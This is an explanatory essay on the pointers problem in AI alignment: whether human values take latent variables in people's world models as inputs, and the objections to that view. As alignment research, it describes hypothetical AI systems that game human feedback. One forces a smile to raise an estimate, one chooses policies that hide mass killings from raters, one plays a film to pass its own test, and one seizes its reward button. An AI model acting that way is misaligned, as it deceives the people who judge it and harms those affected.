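# The Pointers Problem: Why Human Values Refer to High-Level Latent Variables

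## World models, latent variables and expected utility

The pointers problem is a question about what values refer to. People care about other people's happiness, about forests and about fairness, but they know of these things only by inference from what they see and hear, so the inputs to these values are parts of a person's picture of the world. The problem is to say which things in the world, or in another mind's picture of it, correspond to those inputs, and what "correspond" means. John Wentworth gave the question its present form in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He works on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want, where the question matters because an AI system may represent the world in quite different terms from the people it serves. The question draws on ideas from statistics, causal modelling and decision theory, which this section introduces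 using the example of a garden tree.

### Seeing a tree

A woman looks out of her window at a birch. Her eyes receive only a pattern of light. She interprets the patches of white and green as a trunk and leaves, assumes the tree has roots she cannot see, and expects that a dry month would harm it. Her *world model* is her internal description of what exists and how it behaves, which she uses to predict and plan.

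On paper, a world model is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. A variable is anything that could have turned out otherwise: the rainfall in July, the health of the birch, the colour of its leaves, the light at her eye. Draw each as a dot, with an arrow from every cause to its direct effects, and the result is a directed graph: rain → health → leaf colour → light at the eye. As long as no chain of arrows leads back to its own start, mathematicians call it a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each variable also has a rule that gives the probability of its values once the values of its direct causes are fixed. Multiplying the rules gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

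P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

The graph needs far fewer numbers than a plain list of joint probabilities. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2²⁰ joint states, just over a million, and the list needs a probability for each. If no variable has more than two direct causes, the graph needs at most four numbers per variable, or eighty in all. Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) explain in *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* that, as long as the arrows are sparse, the model grows in proportion to the world it describes, while the list grows exponentially.

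An *observable* is a variable whose value the agent receives directly, such as the light at the eye or a sensor reading. A *latent variable* is one that the agent has to infer. The health of the birch is latent and, less obviously, the birch itself is too. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an introduction to Wentworth and Lorell's work, argues that even a ball in plain view is inferred, because a person receives only visual and perhaps tactile data, which the brain assembles into "this specific ball". On this account, the concept of balls in general is even further from the data. The same applies to the birch and to the concept of trees.

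Things with bark also tend to have roots, leaves, wood and a branching trunk. A mind could store each of these correlations separately, or it could invent one unobserved, or latent, variable that accounts for them all. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski compares diagrams of the two approaches for five related variables. Connecting every variable to every other takes ten links, while connecting each to a sixth, latent variable takes five. Demski suggests that people tend to prefer the diagram with the latent variable when it fits the data at least as well, is shorter to describe, or runs faster.

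Wentworth and Lorell call the sixth variable "tree-ness". A child asks why things that have bark also have roots, and the parent answers "because they're trees". This explains little, but it reflects how the parent's model is built. Biologists of the early twentieth century reasoned in the same way when they noticed that some species shared many traits and inferred, sometimes wrongly, a common ancestry that nobody had observed.

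The definition of a world model allows such mistakes, however large. Wentworth and Lorell imagine an agent whose model describes Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and whose goals concern the patterns on that grid. They then connect it to a light sensor and a motor in an office. The agent would predict badly and achieve nothing, but it would still be a valid Bayesian agent, because it would revise its probabilities by the standard rule as data came in. Nothing ties the agent's latents to the real world in the way the sensor ties its observables.

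A world model's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and properties it contains. The woman's ontology includes trees, leaves, rain and health, and a plant pathologist's also includes several species of fungus. Ontologies also differ in their level of detail. A *low-level* world state is a complete description in the most detailed physical terms, down to every particle in the birch. "A healthy birch" is a *high-level* description, which leaves out nearly all of that detail and so fits an enormous number of low-level states equally well. Latent variables can be low-level as well as high-level. Atoms, for example, are latent. As Wentworth notes, even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

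### Choosing an action

A *utility function*, written u, assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent seldom knows which outcome its action will produce, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's *expected utility*.

Suppose the birch's leaves have gone yellow in a dry July. The woman puts the value of a living birch in September at 10 and of a dead one at 0, and an afternoon of hauling water costs her 1. She gives the tree an 80 per cent chance if she waters it and 50 per cent if she doesn't. Watering then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, against 5 for leaving the tree alone, and she fetches the hose. In general the agent picks the action a that maximises

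E[u | do(a)] = Σₓ P(x | do(a)) · u(x)

where E stands for expectation and x runs over the possible outcomes. Both the probabilities and the utilities are the agent's own. She may be quite wrong about birches, and the rule will still tell her to water.

The "do" comes from the theory of causal models associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. Suppose that before opening the curtains, the woman gives the birch an even chance of being healthy. On her model, healthy birches have green leaves 90 per cent of the time and sick ones 30 per cent. If she looks out and sees green, the chance that the tree is healthy rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. If she instead paints the leaves green, the chance stays at 50 per cent. In the graph, do(leaves = green) removes the arrow from health to leaf colour and fixes leaf colour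 at green. This changes the variables downstream, including the light that reaches her eye, but not those upstream.

An agent that chooses in this way follows causal decision theory. Wentworth uses such an agent as a loose theoretical stand-in for a person. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* concedes that anyone who opened up a brain or a neural network would probably find heuristics and approximations rather than a tidy graph with probability tables, though a Bayesian model often matches their behaviour well. The hope that they could also be translated into such a model without losing much is a bet on how minds work. The argument about values requires only that a person have some model, most of whose variables are latent.

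### A large world in a small head

A textbook agent stands outside its environment and can model it in every detail. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes problems that arise when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. One is that the memory holding the agent's model is only a small part of that world, so the model has to describe something far larger than the space it takes up.

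Programmers handle this with *lazy evaluation*. A program cannot store the infinite list of all even numbers, but it can store a one- or two-line rule for generating them (start at 0, keep adding 2) and compute an entry only when another part of the program needs it. Computing the fifth entry takes five small steps.

Wentworth (2020), in *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs*, applies the technique to causal models. His first example has no randomness. The model contains x = 4, a variable "linear" equal to 2x + 3, and a result equal to x² plus linear, which is 27. Applying do(x = 2) produces a copy of the model in which linear is 7 and the result is 11. Applying do(linear = 0) to the original gives a result of 16, with x still at 4, because an override affects only variables downstream of it. Wentworth then lets models contain other models, or copies of themselves. His model of the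 factorial (the product of all whole numbers up to n) includes a copy of itself for n − 1. Its definition takes four lines, though the full causal diagram would be infinite.

The woman at the window therefore needs only one template for trees, with places for species, height and health. A particular tree is the template with some of the values overridden. Her model can contain every birch in Finland, each with its roots and leaves, although she has never thought about any one of them. If a question about one comes up, she can use the template to answer it. This compactness depends on repetition, and Wentworth and Lorell claim it only for worlds with a lot of compressible structure. They describe how a very large model would absorb new evidence as an open problem.

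Choice can be lazy as well. Suppose that utility is a sum over a vast number of variables, u = f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ), and that the decision between actions a and b affects only X₃. Every other term is the same on both sides and cancels:

E[u | do(a)] − E[u | do(b)] = E[f₃(X₃) | do(a)] − E[f₃(X₃) | do(b)]

The agent finds the better action without computing u. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone choosing between a lamb karahi and a burrito for lunch can ignore his father's collection of old milk bottles, even if he is very fond of it, because it will be the same whichever meal he eats. In a reply to Demski's 2021 post, Wentworth drew the stronger conclusion that people probably never evaluate their values at all, and only compare actions whose effects differ in fairly simple ways. A utility function can therefore depend on variables that the agent will never compute.

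Wentworth's 2020 argument takes only lazy evaluation from the study of embedded agents. He otherwise assumes a clean boundary between agent and environment, which avoids the other puzzles of embeddedness.

### Where the name comes from

Demski's first post on "stable pointers to value" appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2017, according to the bibliography of MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, the web edition of his essay with Garrabrant. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the theory of AI alignment.) The sequel, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), concerns a machine that people teach to build bridges by showing it examples. If the machine learns to recognise success from its camera image, it can pass its own test by playing a film of bridge-building in front of the camera. Demski therefore considers a machine that learns a model of the world only to predict,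 and separately learns which states *of the model* count as a finished bridge. Playing the film would not produce a finished bridge in the model, so that trick should fail.

Moving the goal from the camera image into the world model was progress, but it left open how to pick out the right variable in the model. People labelled the training examples, so the hypothesis that "bridge" means "whatever these people labelled a bridge" fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does. More examples cannot distinguish the two, because people would have to label those as well.

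Wentworth published his post on 18 November 2020. He took the problem's name from Demski but was not entirely sure they meant the same problem; Demski replied that they did. The post's central claim is that the inputs to human values are latent variables in human world models. Peter de Blanc had already addressed a related case in 2011, in which a single agent replaces its own ontology with a new one.

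By his own account, Wentworth came to the claim through economics. In the second half of 2020, he was looking for fields that might already have solved part of the alignment problem under another name, and he read up on the theory of the firm, which is about why companies exist and why they do some things in-house and buy others on the market. Most of the literature was of little use to him, but he took one idea from it, that sometimes nobody can tell what happened, even in hindsight. This makes incentives hard to design, because nobody can assign blame for a mistake without knowing who made it.

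He then considers cases where nobody can tell, even in hindsight, how good the outcome was. He imagines paying someone to etch his name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If a technician leaves the name off, the customer doesn't get what he wanted, and he may never find out. The mathematics of expected utility requires only that the inputs to u be variables in the agent's model. The agent may never learn the values of those variables, although people usually think of utility as something they will eventually learn.

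Readers interpreted the post in several ways, and on 5 January 2021 Demski distinguished five problems that they had conflated. First, people cannot judge options well enough for a machine to just maximise their judgements. Second, designers cannot write human values out in full, so they must somehow direct a machine at values it has yet to learn. Third, behaviour alone is compatible with too many different sets of values. Fourth, it may be easier for a machine that is still uncertain what people want to change what they want. Fifth, even an exact record of someone's values would not tell a machine what to do if the record and the machine use different ontologies. Demski calls this last problem the *ontology mismatch problem*. Wentworth's post also touches on the limits of human judgement, but on Demski's reading its main subject is ontology mismatch.

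## The argument that the inputs to human values are latent variables

Decision theory allows a utility function to depend on variables the agent will never observe, but it doesn't settle whether human values depend on such variables. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that they do, and he supports this with a list of observations about what people care about. Put in order, the observations form an argument by elimination, where each step rules out one candidate for the input to human values.

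1. People value things they will never observe. A woman may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily somewhere, and never find out. So the inputs to her values can't all be observables.
2. More data would not settle every such question. Nobody can take in the state of the whole world, but the kind of data matters too. A smile may be a sign of happiness or a rictus grin, and a thousand more photographs of the face may not reveal which. So the inputs can't be whatever further observation would eventually reveal, either.
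3. What people value are high-level things, such as other people, trees and cars. They don't care about molecules directly, and they had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. So the inputs aren't complete low-level world states.
4. People want these things to be so, and do not merely want to believe it. If a machine tricks a man into thinking that all is well, whether on purpose or by accident, that does not make all well. So the inputs aren't his own estimates.
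5. Some of the things people value may not exist. A person can be wrong about which high-level things the world contains, and can care about the happiness of ghosts. So the inputs can't simply be the real objects, because a person can have the value without there being any object.

That leaves the latent variables in the person's world model as the inputs to their values. Wentworth claims this for most human values, so he can allow that some people also value a taste or the warmth of the sun for its own sake. Such values come about as close as any to having observables as inputs.

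The step about things people won't observe is more secure than the step about things that don't exist. Anyone who has made a will has acted on a wish about things she won't observe. But someone could resist the second step by holding that a value takes the real birch as its input when there is a birch and misfires when there is none.

### A smile, seen and forced

Causal models give a precise form to the claim that people want more than a belief. Suppose a man thinks his neighbour is happy with probability 0.7. When she is happy she smiles 90 per cent of the time, and when she isn't, 30 per cent. He puts the value of her being happy at 1 and of her being unhappy at 0, so his expected utility is just the probability that she is happy. He sees her smile:

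P(happy | smile) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875

Had she not smiled, his estimate would have dropped to 0.07 / 0.28, or 0.25. Now suppose that someone forces her to smile. As with the birch's painted leaves, the sign no longer carries any news:

P(happy | do(smile)) = 0.7

A helper that relies on the man's estimate will get this wrong. Suppose it can either force a smile or arrange a visit from an old friend. The visit would raise the chance that the neighbour is happy to 0.8 without directly manipulating her expression. The man knows of neither plan, so he keeps using his old probabilities to judge her happiness from her face. After the visit she smiles with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, so his estimate averages 0.78 × 0.875 + 0.22 × 0.25, or about 0.74.

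| Plan | Chance that she is happy | His average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Arrange a visit | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Force a smile | 0.70 | 0.875 |

The visit is the best plan by the man's own values. But a helper that maximises his estimate will force the smile, which works only as long as he doesn't find out, because his estimate would then go back to 0.7.

The man's model represents her happiness and his estimate of it as separate variables, so it can represent a case in which she is miserable and he thinks her happy. He can therefore value her happiness without ever knowing whether she is happy. But the example assumes that there is a fact about whether she is happy and that his variable refers to it.

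### The type error

Wentworth values the actual state of the world, and he wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him. But the inputs to his values are high-level variables in his own model, and some of them may not correspond to anything in the world. He concludes that it is a type error to talk about his values "actually being satisfied".

Programmers use the term for an operation applied to the wrong kind of thing, such as dividing a word by three. Write X for the set of states that a person's model can describe and W for the set of states the world can be in. Her utility function takes members of X and returns numbers:

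u : X → ℝ

The function u, which represents a person's values, assigns a number to each state of her model of the world. It doesn't take states of the world itself as inputs, so u(w) is undefined if w is such a state. Asking whether the world satisfies her values means asking for u(w), so the question has no defined answer.

A programmer would often repair such an error with a conversion, here a function t from W to X that takes a state of the world w and returns the values of her model's variables. Then u(t(w)) is a number that measures how good the world is by her own values. The pointers problem is to find t and to say what makes a candidate for t correct.

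Wentworth doubts that t exists for every variable. People have a concept of a perpetual motion machine, and there is probably nothing for it to refer to. He is more hopeful about trees. The concept "tree" points to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, and even an alien with a radically different world model could notice it, because examining one tree yields information about others. (His later work on natural latents tries to make this precise.)

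The type-error claim is therefore weaker than it first sounds. It is true of u alone, and it makes talk of satisfied values incomplete, but not meaningless, until someone supplies t. Wentworth himself needs to talk this way, because he objects to machines that optimise people's estimates and admits that this objection makes sense only if there is a real value that the estimates can differ from. Without some t, the middle column of the table above could not be filled in.

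### Whose model should a helper use?

Suppose a machine is meant to help the woman whose birch is yellowing, and it somehow has her exact utility function. It also needs probabilities to choose an action.

The machine could take them from her model. The calculation would then make sense, because her model defines every variable in u, but the answer may be bad. Suppose she thinks yellow leaves mean the tree needs water. If the cause is actually a fungus that thrives in wet soil, a machine using her model will water the tree and kill it.

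The machine could instead use its own model, which contains fungal threads, root tissue and the flow of sugars, and predicts very well. But u takes "healthy birch" as an input, and the machine's model may have no such variable. The model might predict that a birch with half its roots dead will stay green for another six summers, but that doesn't settle whether the birch is healthy. The machine may be able to predict every leaf and still lack the input for u. Wentworth compares this to learning to imitate grep, a program that searches text, without any access to text.

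Demski suggested in the discussion under Wentworth's post that the machine should use the person's *prior*, the probabilities she assigns before seeing the evidence, as well as her utility function. If a machine believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't trust that belief, she has no reason to want plans based on it, even if the machine has her utility function right. If she would trust the machine's conclusions given its evidence, then a machine that starts from her prior and sees that evidence will reach them too. Demski meant the prior that people would endorse on reflection, not their current beliefs, which he considers badly broken.

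Vanessa Kosoy, in a review that appears below *The Pointers Problem*, made a similar point in more formal terms. She argued that Wentworth leaves out the fact that people learn. A person doesn't have one fixed world model, and what looks like one is better seen as a prior over many. In her proposal, the person has a coarse picture of the world with a set of states S₀, and a reward function r that assigns a number to each. Every detailed hypothesis she might come to believe has its own states S, together with an interpretation map ι that assigns each detailed state to a coarse one. The reward of a detailed state s is then

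r(ι(s))

Suppose the coarse picture distinguishes only a living birch from a dead one. The thirst hypothesis and the fungus hypothesis each come with a rule for which of their states count as "living". When the woman switches from the thirst hypothesis to the fungus hypothesis, her wish for a living birch still applies.

On this proposal, the conversion is part of the woman's own prior, so the helper doesn't have to invent one. But the coarse picture can never change, because the prior excludes any hypothesis that fits no interpretation map, however well it predicts. Kosoy also asked how a machine with the same prior as the woman could do better than she does, if she already acts nearly as well as that prior allows. Kosoy's answer is that the machine has other ways of observing and acting, including access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses than the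 woman can. Kosoy left open how such a machine should treat hypotheses that no observation can tell apart.

This eases the dilemma when the person could have come to hold the better theory while keeping her coarse picture of the world, but the helper still faces it when that picture is itself wrong.

### Errors in the machine's model

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already warned about latent variables and values in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, but he was concerned with latent variables in the AI's model. An AI that learns what people want by watching what they do never observes their values, so it treats the value function as a latent variable and infers it from behaviour. Steinhardt warned that an AI can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong value function.

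He calls a model *well-specified* if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data, and *mis-specified* if none does. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve is mis-specified. It may predict well on the part of the curve the data came from and badly elsewhere, and no amount of data from that same part will fix this.

In one of Steinhardt's examples, a model infers how much consumers like various drinks from what they buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the model has no variable for temperature. It may attribute the preference to something else correlated with warm weather, estimate everyone's tastes with less certainty, or assign the drinks more similar utilities so that chance can explain why people switch between them. In each case it may still predict purchases well on similar data while being wrong about what people like. Steinhardt calls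 it a sleight of hand to label a variable "the utility function" and then assume that it is one.

Adhyyan Narang replied that the problem is the data, which may be too scarce or not rich enough to identify the latents. He thought the lack of richness would matter only in a mis-specified model, but the example of the neighbour's smile suggests that it can also matter in a well-specified one. Suppose a second observer thinks she is happy with probability 0.3, and that she smiles 30 per cent of the time when happy and 90 per cent when unhappy. His model predicts a smile with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.72, the same as the first man's. Every record of her smiles therefore fits both models equally well, and both could be well-specified. Yet after a smile, the first man puts the chance that she is happy at 0.875 and the second at 0.125. To decide between the models, they would need another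 kind of data, such as her own account of how she feels, and a model of how that account relates to her happiness.

Statisticians face a version of this. Imai (2021), in *Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, notes that the latent variables statisticians use often stand for constructs such as intelligence, well-being and social integration. Researchers estimate a factor like well-being from several measured items and then treat it as a cause of some outcome. But the standard factor model is compatible with more than one causal diagram, and fitting it doesn't establish that the factor causes anything.

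Steinhardt's remedy is to require that a model predict well both on the usual sort of data and in a wide range of situations that could have arisen but didn't. The model then has to get right any aspect of a utility function that would change someone's action in one of those situations. He doesn't claim to know how to train such a model, since nobody observes those situations.

Wentworth considers the problem worse than Steinhardt does. The value function's inputs are latents in the *human's* model, which can also be mis-specified. Engineers can improve the AI's model but cannot choose the human's. Wentworth says even a perfectly specified AI model would have to represent either the world or the human's model badly.

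That last claim is too strong. A machine may well be able to represent both the world and the woman's model of it accurately, since her model is part of the world. It could then predict what she would call a healthy birch and when she would be mistaken by her own standards. But those predictions would not settle which things in the machine's accurate picture should count as what she wants. So the dilemma is about how to connect the two representations.

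### If physics fixes everything

A physicalist may find nothing puzzling about the inputs to values, since two worlds identical in every particle could not differ in the health of a birch. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience* and say that the high-level facts supervene on the low-level ones. If it holds, the birch's health is some function g of the low-level state w, and the woman's utility is u(g(w)), which is a function of the physical state.

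Wentworth concedes that the things he values are "in principle a function of low-level world state", and adds that he doesn't directly care about molecules. The concession does little to weaken his argument, because supervenience guarantees that such a function exists without identifying it.

Suppose someone fells the birch and the stump puts up new shoots. One candidate for g counts a birch as alive while its roots live, and another only while its trunk does. Until the felling, the two agree about every birch the woman has looked at and every decision she has made. Both are valid functions of the particles, so the particles can't determine which is right. If anything does, it is the woman's concept of a birch and what she would say about the stump. Finding g is the same task as finding the conversion t.

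Her great-grandmother also wanted her birches to live, though she had no variables for particles. If physicists one day replace particles with something else, they will need a new g, but the wish about the birches will stay the same. The objection does show that the word "input" needs to be used carefully. Her values depend on the physical state of the world in the sense that changing it enough would change how well things are going for her, but she doesn't hold those values in physical terms.

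### The tree and the tree-variable

The sentence "the birch has white bark" uses the word "birch" to talk about a tree, while "'birch' has five letters" only mentions the word. A critic might say that Wentworth confuses using a word with mentioning it, because the woman wants the *tree* to live and has no wishes about a variable in her head.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), illustrates this point. Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you would think and feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. He thought you would not plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of having done them. Likewise, if the woman cared only about what her model contained, an electrode that made her certain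 of the birch's health would serve her as well as a living birch.

Wentworth agrees with Nozick. The electrode changes her estimate of the birch's health but not the health itself, just as the forced smile doesn't change the neighbour's happiness. He also says that latent variables feel from the inside like real things in the world that one can learn about, rather than like variables, which is why he calls them pointers. She uses the variable to refer to the tree, and her wish is about the tree. Some people might gladly enter Nozick's machine, but the argument requires only that many human wishes are about the world rather than about experiences.

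The critic is right that "values are a function of latent variables" is easy to read as a claim about what people care *about*, and that it is false on that reading. It is also correct to say that the birch is alive, as its owner wished, provided that "birch" refers to something.

The critic and Wentworth both need to explain what makes a variable refer to something. It isn't enough to say that a variable refers to whatever normally causes it to take the values it does, because a long chain of causes leads to the woman's belief that there is a birch outside. The chain includes the tree, the surface of its bark, the light crossing the garden and the image on her retina, and this account gives no way to choose among them. A machine that chose the image could satisfy her wish with a painted screen.

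### Preferences with gaps

People don't rank every pair of outcomes, as a utility function does. The woman may prefer neither a living birch nor the lake view it blocks, yet not be indifferent between them, because adding a small sum of money to one option doesn't settle her choice. Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a *partial order* and one without gaps a *total order*.

Wentworth agreed, in the discussion under his post, that human values are probably only partly ordered. He replied that this changes very little, because one can represent a partial order as a set of total ones. Think of the woman as a committee whose members each have a utility function. She prefers A to B when every member does:

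A is better than B if uᵢ(A) > uᵢ(B) for every member i

Suppose one member scores the living birch at 10 and the view at 4, and the other scores them at 3 and 8. They disagree, so she has no preference between the two. Both would rather have a healthy birch than a diseased one in the same spot, so she would too. Each member's utility function still takes the health of the birch, a latent variable, as an input, so the pointers problem arises for each member.

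The reply is sound but limited, because it still relies on the assumption that each member of the committee is an ideal maximiser, and other critics reject that assumption too.

### People without utility functions

Many others besides Wentworth make this assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that several leading methods of training AI systems on human behaviour or judgements assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. Researchers also tend to describe training failures as a mismatch between the function the system learned and the one people intended.

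*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* accepts that a sufficiently complicated utility function could, in principle, model anyone's preferences, but so could countless other kinds of model. The essay is about which model is most useful and least likely to mislead. It argues that utility functions suit the design of an AI, which should be predictable and have stable preferences, but suit people badly because people have neither quality.

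Two critics raised the matter in the comments on Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. One wrote that people do not have utility functions. This was probably Alex Turner, since the comment relies on shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. In this theory, human values are many separate influences, or shards, built up through learning. Each shard makes certain thoughts and decisions more or less likely. For example, one might push a person towards buying ice cream, and another towards thinking for a minute longer.

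Demski answered that he doesn't like utility functions either, partly because of the pointers problem. He asked what a utility function would take as its input, since nobody has settled on a suitable low-level description of the universe. He would rather start from a person's expected values and not worry about what function, if any, lies behind them. The woman can value the prospect that the birch lives without assigning a number to every complete history of the universe in which it lives.

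The other critic was probably Charlie Steiner, who wrote *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of posts about how human values exist within models of humans. He objected to the idea that fixed, precise values already exist. If they don't, he argued, it is odd to call a machine's version of them "approximate", because there is nothing specific for it to approximate. An earlier comment under Wentworth's post made the same case using fractions close to π. The fraction 22/7 is good and 355/113 is better but harder to remember. Neither is the *true* fraction for π, and which one to use depends on the purpose. The comment argued that human values involve a vast number of such choices.

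Wentworth replied with the example of a robot that he builds and programs with a utility function. An observer could describe the robot as a circuit or as a sequence of machine instructions, and might ascribe different goals to it at each level. Yet "the utility function I programmed" still refers to one definite thing. So a system may have definite values even if an observer can interpret it as wanting several different things. This is correct, but it doesn't show that people do have definite values, because the robot's function is definite by virtue of someone having written it down, which no one has done for a person.

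If the critics are right, parts of the argument fail. There is no exact gap between the man's estimate and his true utility, because there is no true utility. The strict claim of a type error, which was about the domain of a function, also fails. And there may be a range of acceptable conversions from the world to a person's concepts rather than a single correct one.

The five steps hold almost unchanged, because none of them involves a number or a maximum. A person with muddled and changeable wishes can still hope that a missing friend is happy, lack the data to find out, and want more than the comforting belief that the friend is happy. The objects of her wishes are still high-level things that she infers, and she can still be wrong about whether they exist. Even Turner's comment describes shards that take latent variables as their input. On his account, losing one of those variables does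 less damage, since the shards that don't depend on it keep working. The helper also has more room for error if the woman's idea of a healthy birch is vague, because several interpretations of it may be good enough, but it still has to find something in its own model that counts as the birch.

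## Pictures of possible worlds, and strangers one never meets

A machine meant to serve people's values could learn them by asking people to judge outcomes or by watching what they choose. If the inputs to human values are latent variables, both kinds of evidence can be inadequate, even when people judge honestly and choose well. Wentworth gives an example of each in *The Pointers Problem*. In the first, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings to hide mass killing. In the second, a man's choices never affect a certain stranger, so they can't reveal how much he cares about her.

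### Killings that nobody reports

Nobody can inspect a whole world, so the AI in the first case shows people a sample of photographs, video and written descriptions. In one of two worlds, a genocide is under way in a country that the news rarely covers. The rater would much prefer the world without it, but she will probably rate the two about the same unless the AI picks pictures that show it. The AI has no reason to pick those pictures unless it already knows that genocide matters to her, and it is showing her pictures to find out what matters to her.

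Choosing pictures at random doesn't help much. If one picture in ten thousand shows any trace of the killing, a rater who looks at two hundred has a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. The traces she does see will mostly be news broadcasts, since that is how news of mass killings usually spreads. When she gives those worlds low ratings, the AI may conclude that she objects to news coverage of mass graves rather than to the killing itself.

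Suppose the AI must choose between two policies. Policy A carries a 10 per cent chance of a mass killing, which the press would report 90 per cent of the time. Policy B carries a 30 per cent chance, but the press would report a killing only 5 per cent of the time. Raters score a world 0 if they see a report of a killing and 1 if they don't. By their own values, a world is worth 0 if a killing happens and 1 if it doesn't.

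| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mass killing | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the press reports a killing | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Chance that raters see a report | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| Average rating | 0.91 | 0.985 |
| Average value in fact | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Policy B gets better ratings than policy A, even though a killing is three times as likely under B. If k is the chance of a killing and r is the chance that a killing is reported, the average rating is 1 − kr and the average value is 1 − k. The AI can therefore raise its ratings by preventing either killings or reports. Policy A would match B's rating only if the press missed 85 per cent of the killings under A.

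The raters mistakenly assume that no killing happened when they see no report. If they knew the first two rows of the table, they would work out that under policy B, a world with no report has a 0.285 / 0.985, or 29 per cent, chance of containing a killing. They would score it at 0.71 instead of 1, and their average rating for B would drop to 0.985 × 0.71, which is the correct 0.70. But they would need to know how each policy changes what reaches them, and a capable AI may find ways of changing it that they haven't thought of.

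The problem gets worse as the AI considers more options. Among a million possible worlds, the one with the highest rating may well be rated so highly because something hides its faults. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski's follow-up, calls this the problem of *siren worlds*. He points out that even a perfect model of human judgement would not solve it. Such a model would correctly predict that raters give policy B a rating of 0.985.

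### Ranking actions instead

The obvious fix is for the AI to tell people what it could do and have them rank the actions. This works for policies A and B, because almost anyone told that B triples the chance of a mass killing and nearly silences the press will choose A. In general, people would rank actions by expected utility under their own model, the only place where the inputs to u are defined. Wentworth accepts that this method might work for ideal reasoners with accurate models, unlimited computing power, and exact knowledge of where the AI's actions fit into those models. For real people, it can fail in three ways.

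The first is limited computation. A plan with thirty steps, each of which can turn out in two ways, has about a billion possible courses. Someone who considered one every second would need 34 years. The AI could summarise the plan, but then people would be ranking the summary, and anything it left out would have no effect on the ranking, just as the genocide had no effect when it was missing from the pictures.

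People's models are also inaccurate. The birch owner who thinks her tree is thirsty when it has a fungus will rank "water the tree" above "drain the soil" however long she thinks about it. Wentworth adds that it is unclear what an accurate model would be here. Accuracy usually means predicting sense data well, and the two observers of the neighbour's smile predicted it equally well but disagreed about whether she was happy.

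Finally, an action may have no place in a person's model. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might not fit the world model of a premodern thinker. For instance, an AI might offer to move a gene from a soil bacterium into a medieval farmer's crop, so that the plants produce a poison that kills caterpillars. The farmer's model has variables for seed, soil and weather but none for genes, so the action's expected utility for him is undefined. The AI could instead offer "seed that caterpillars won't eat", which he would understand and probably like. But this describes the action by an effect that the AI has selected, so the farmer is again judging a picture of a world.

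### Who would be a better judge?

The limits of human judgement give rise to what Demski calls the *amplified values* problem. It is easy to say that people evaluate their values imprecisely, but hard to say what it would mean for them to do it more precisely. He lists four proposals:

- *Iterated amplification* takes the answer a person would give with help from other people who have the same kind of help.
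- *Debate* takes the position that wins an idealised debate between AI systems in front of human judges.
- *Coherent extrapolated volition* takes what people would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together.
- *Recursive reward modelling* takes a utility function that people write with the help of powerful AI agents, which they have aligned by the same process.

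Demski asks for a practical method as well as a definition. A machine could not simulate the idealised society in the third proposal, for example, so it would have to estimate what that society would decide. Wentworth replies that amplification should help people compare actions whose effects differ in more complicated ways.

Debate would probably deal with policy B, because an opponent would only have to point out that a killing would go unreported. This relies on a hypothesis that Demski attributes to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, that there are no indescribable hellworlds. Under this hypothesis, every bad proposal has some objection that a person could understand and that would lead them to reject it. The hypothesis clearly holds for genocide, but Demski was pessimistic about it in general, because people with enough time for philosophical reflection might find important faults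 too complex for a debate to reveal.

More help with thinking mainly addresses the limits on computation, though it could also correct the birch owner's mistake about the fungus. The farmer would need years of genetics lessons, which would change the model in which his values are defined. An amplification scheme would then have to specify what happens to those values.

### Tampering with the reward or with the person

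An AI that learns from people's reactions may also try to influence those reactions. Researchers use the term *wireheading* for an agent that gets the signal of success without succeeding. Demski distinguishes the problem of an AI tampering with its own reward from the problem of it tampering with people's values.

The first problem arises if someone rewards a machine by pressing a button. The machine does best by seizing the button and pressing it continuously. Demski calls this the easy problem because it has a known solution, which he credits to Daniel Dewey. In this solution, the machine predicts the outcome of each plan and scores that outcome with its current utility function. Seizing the button then scores badly, for the same reason that playing a film of a bridge does not count as building one.

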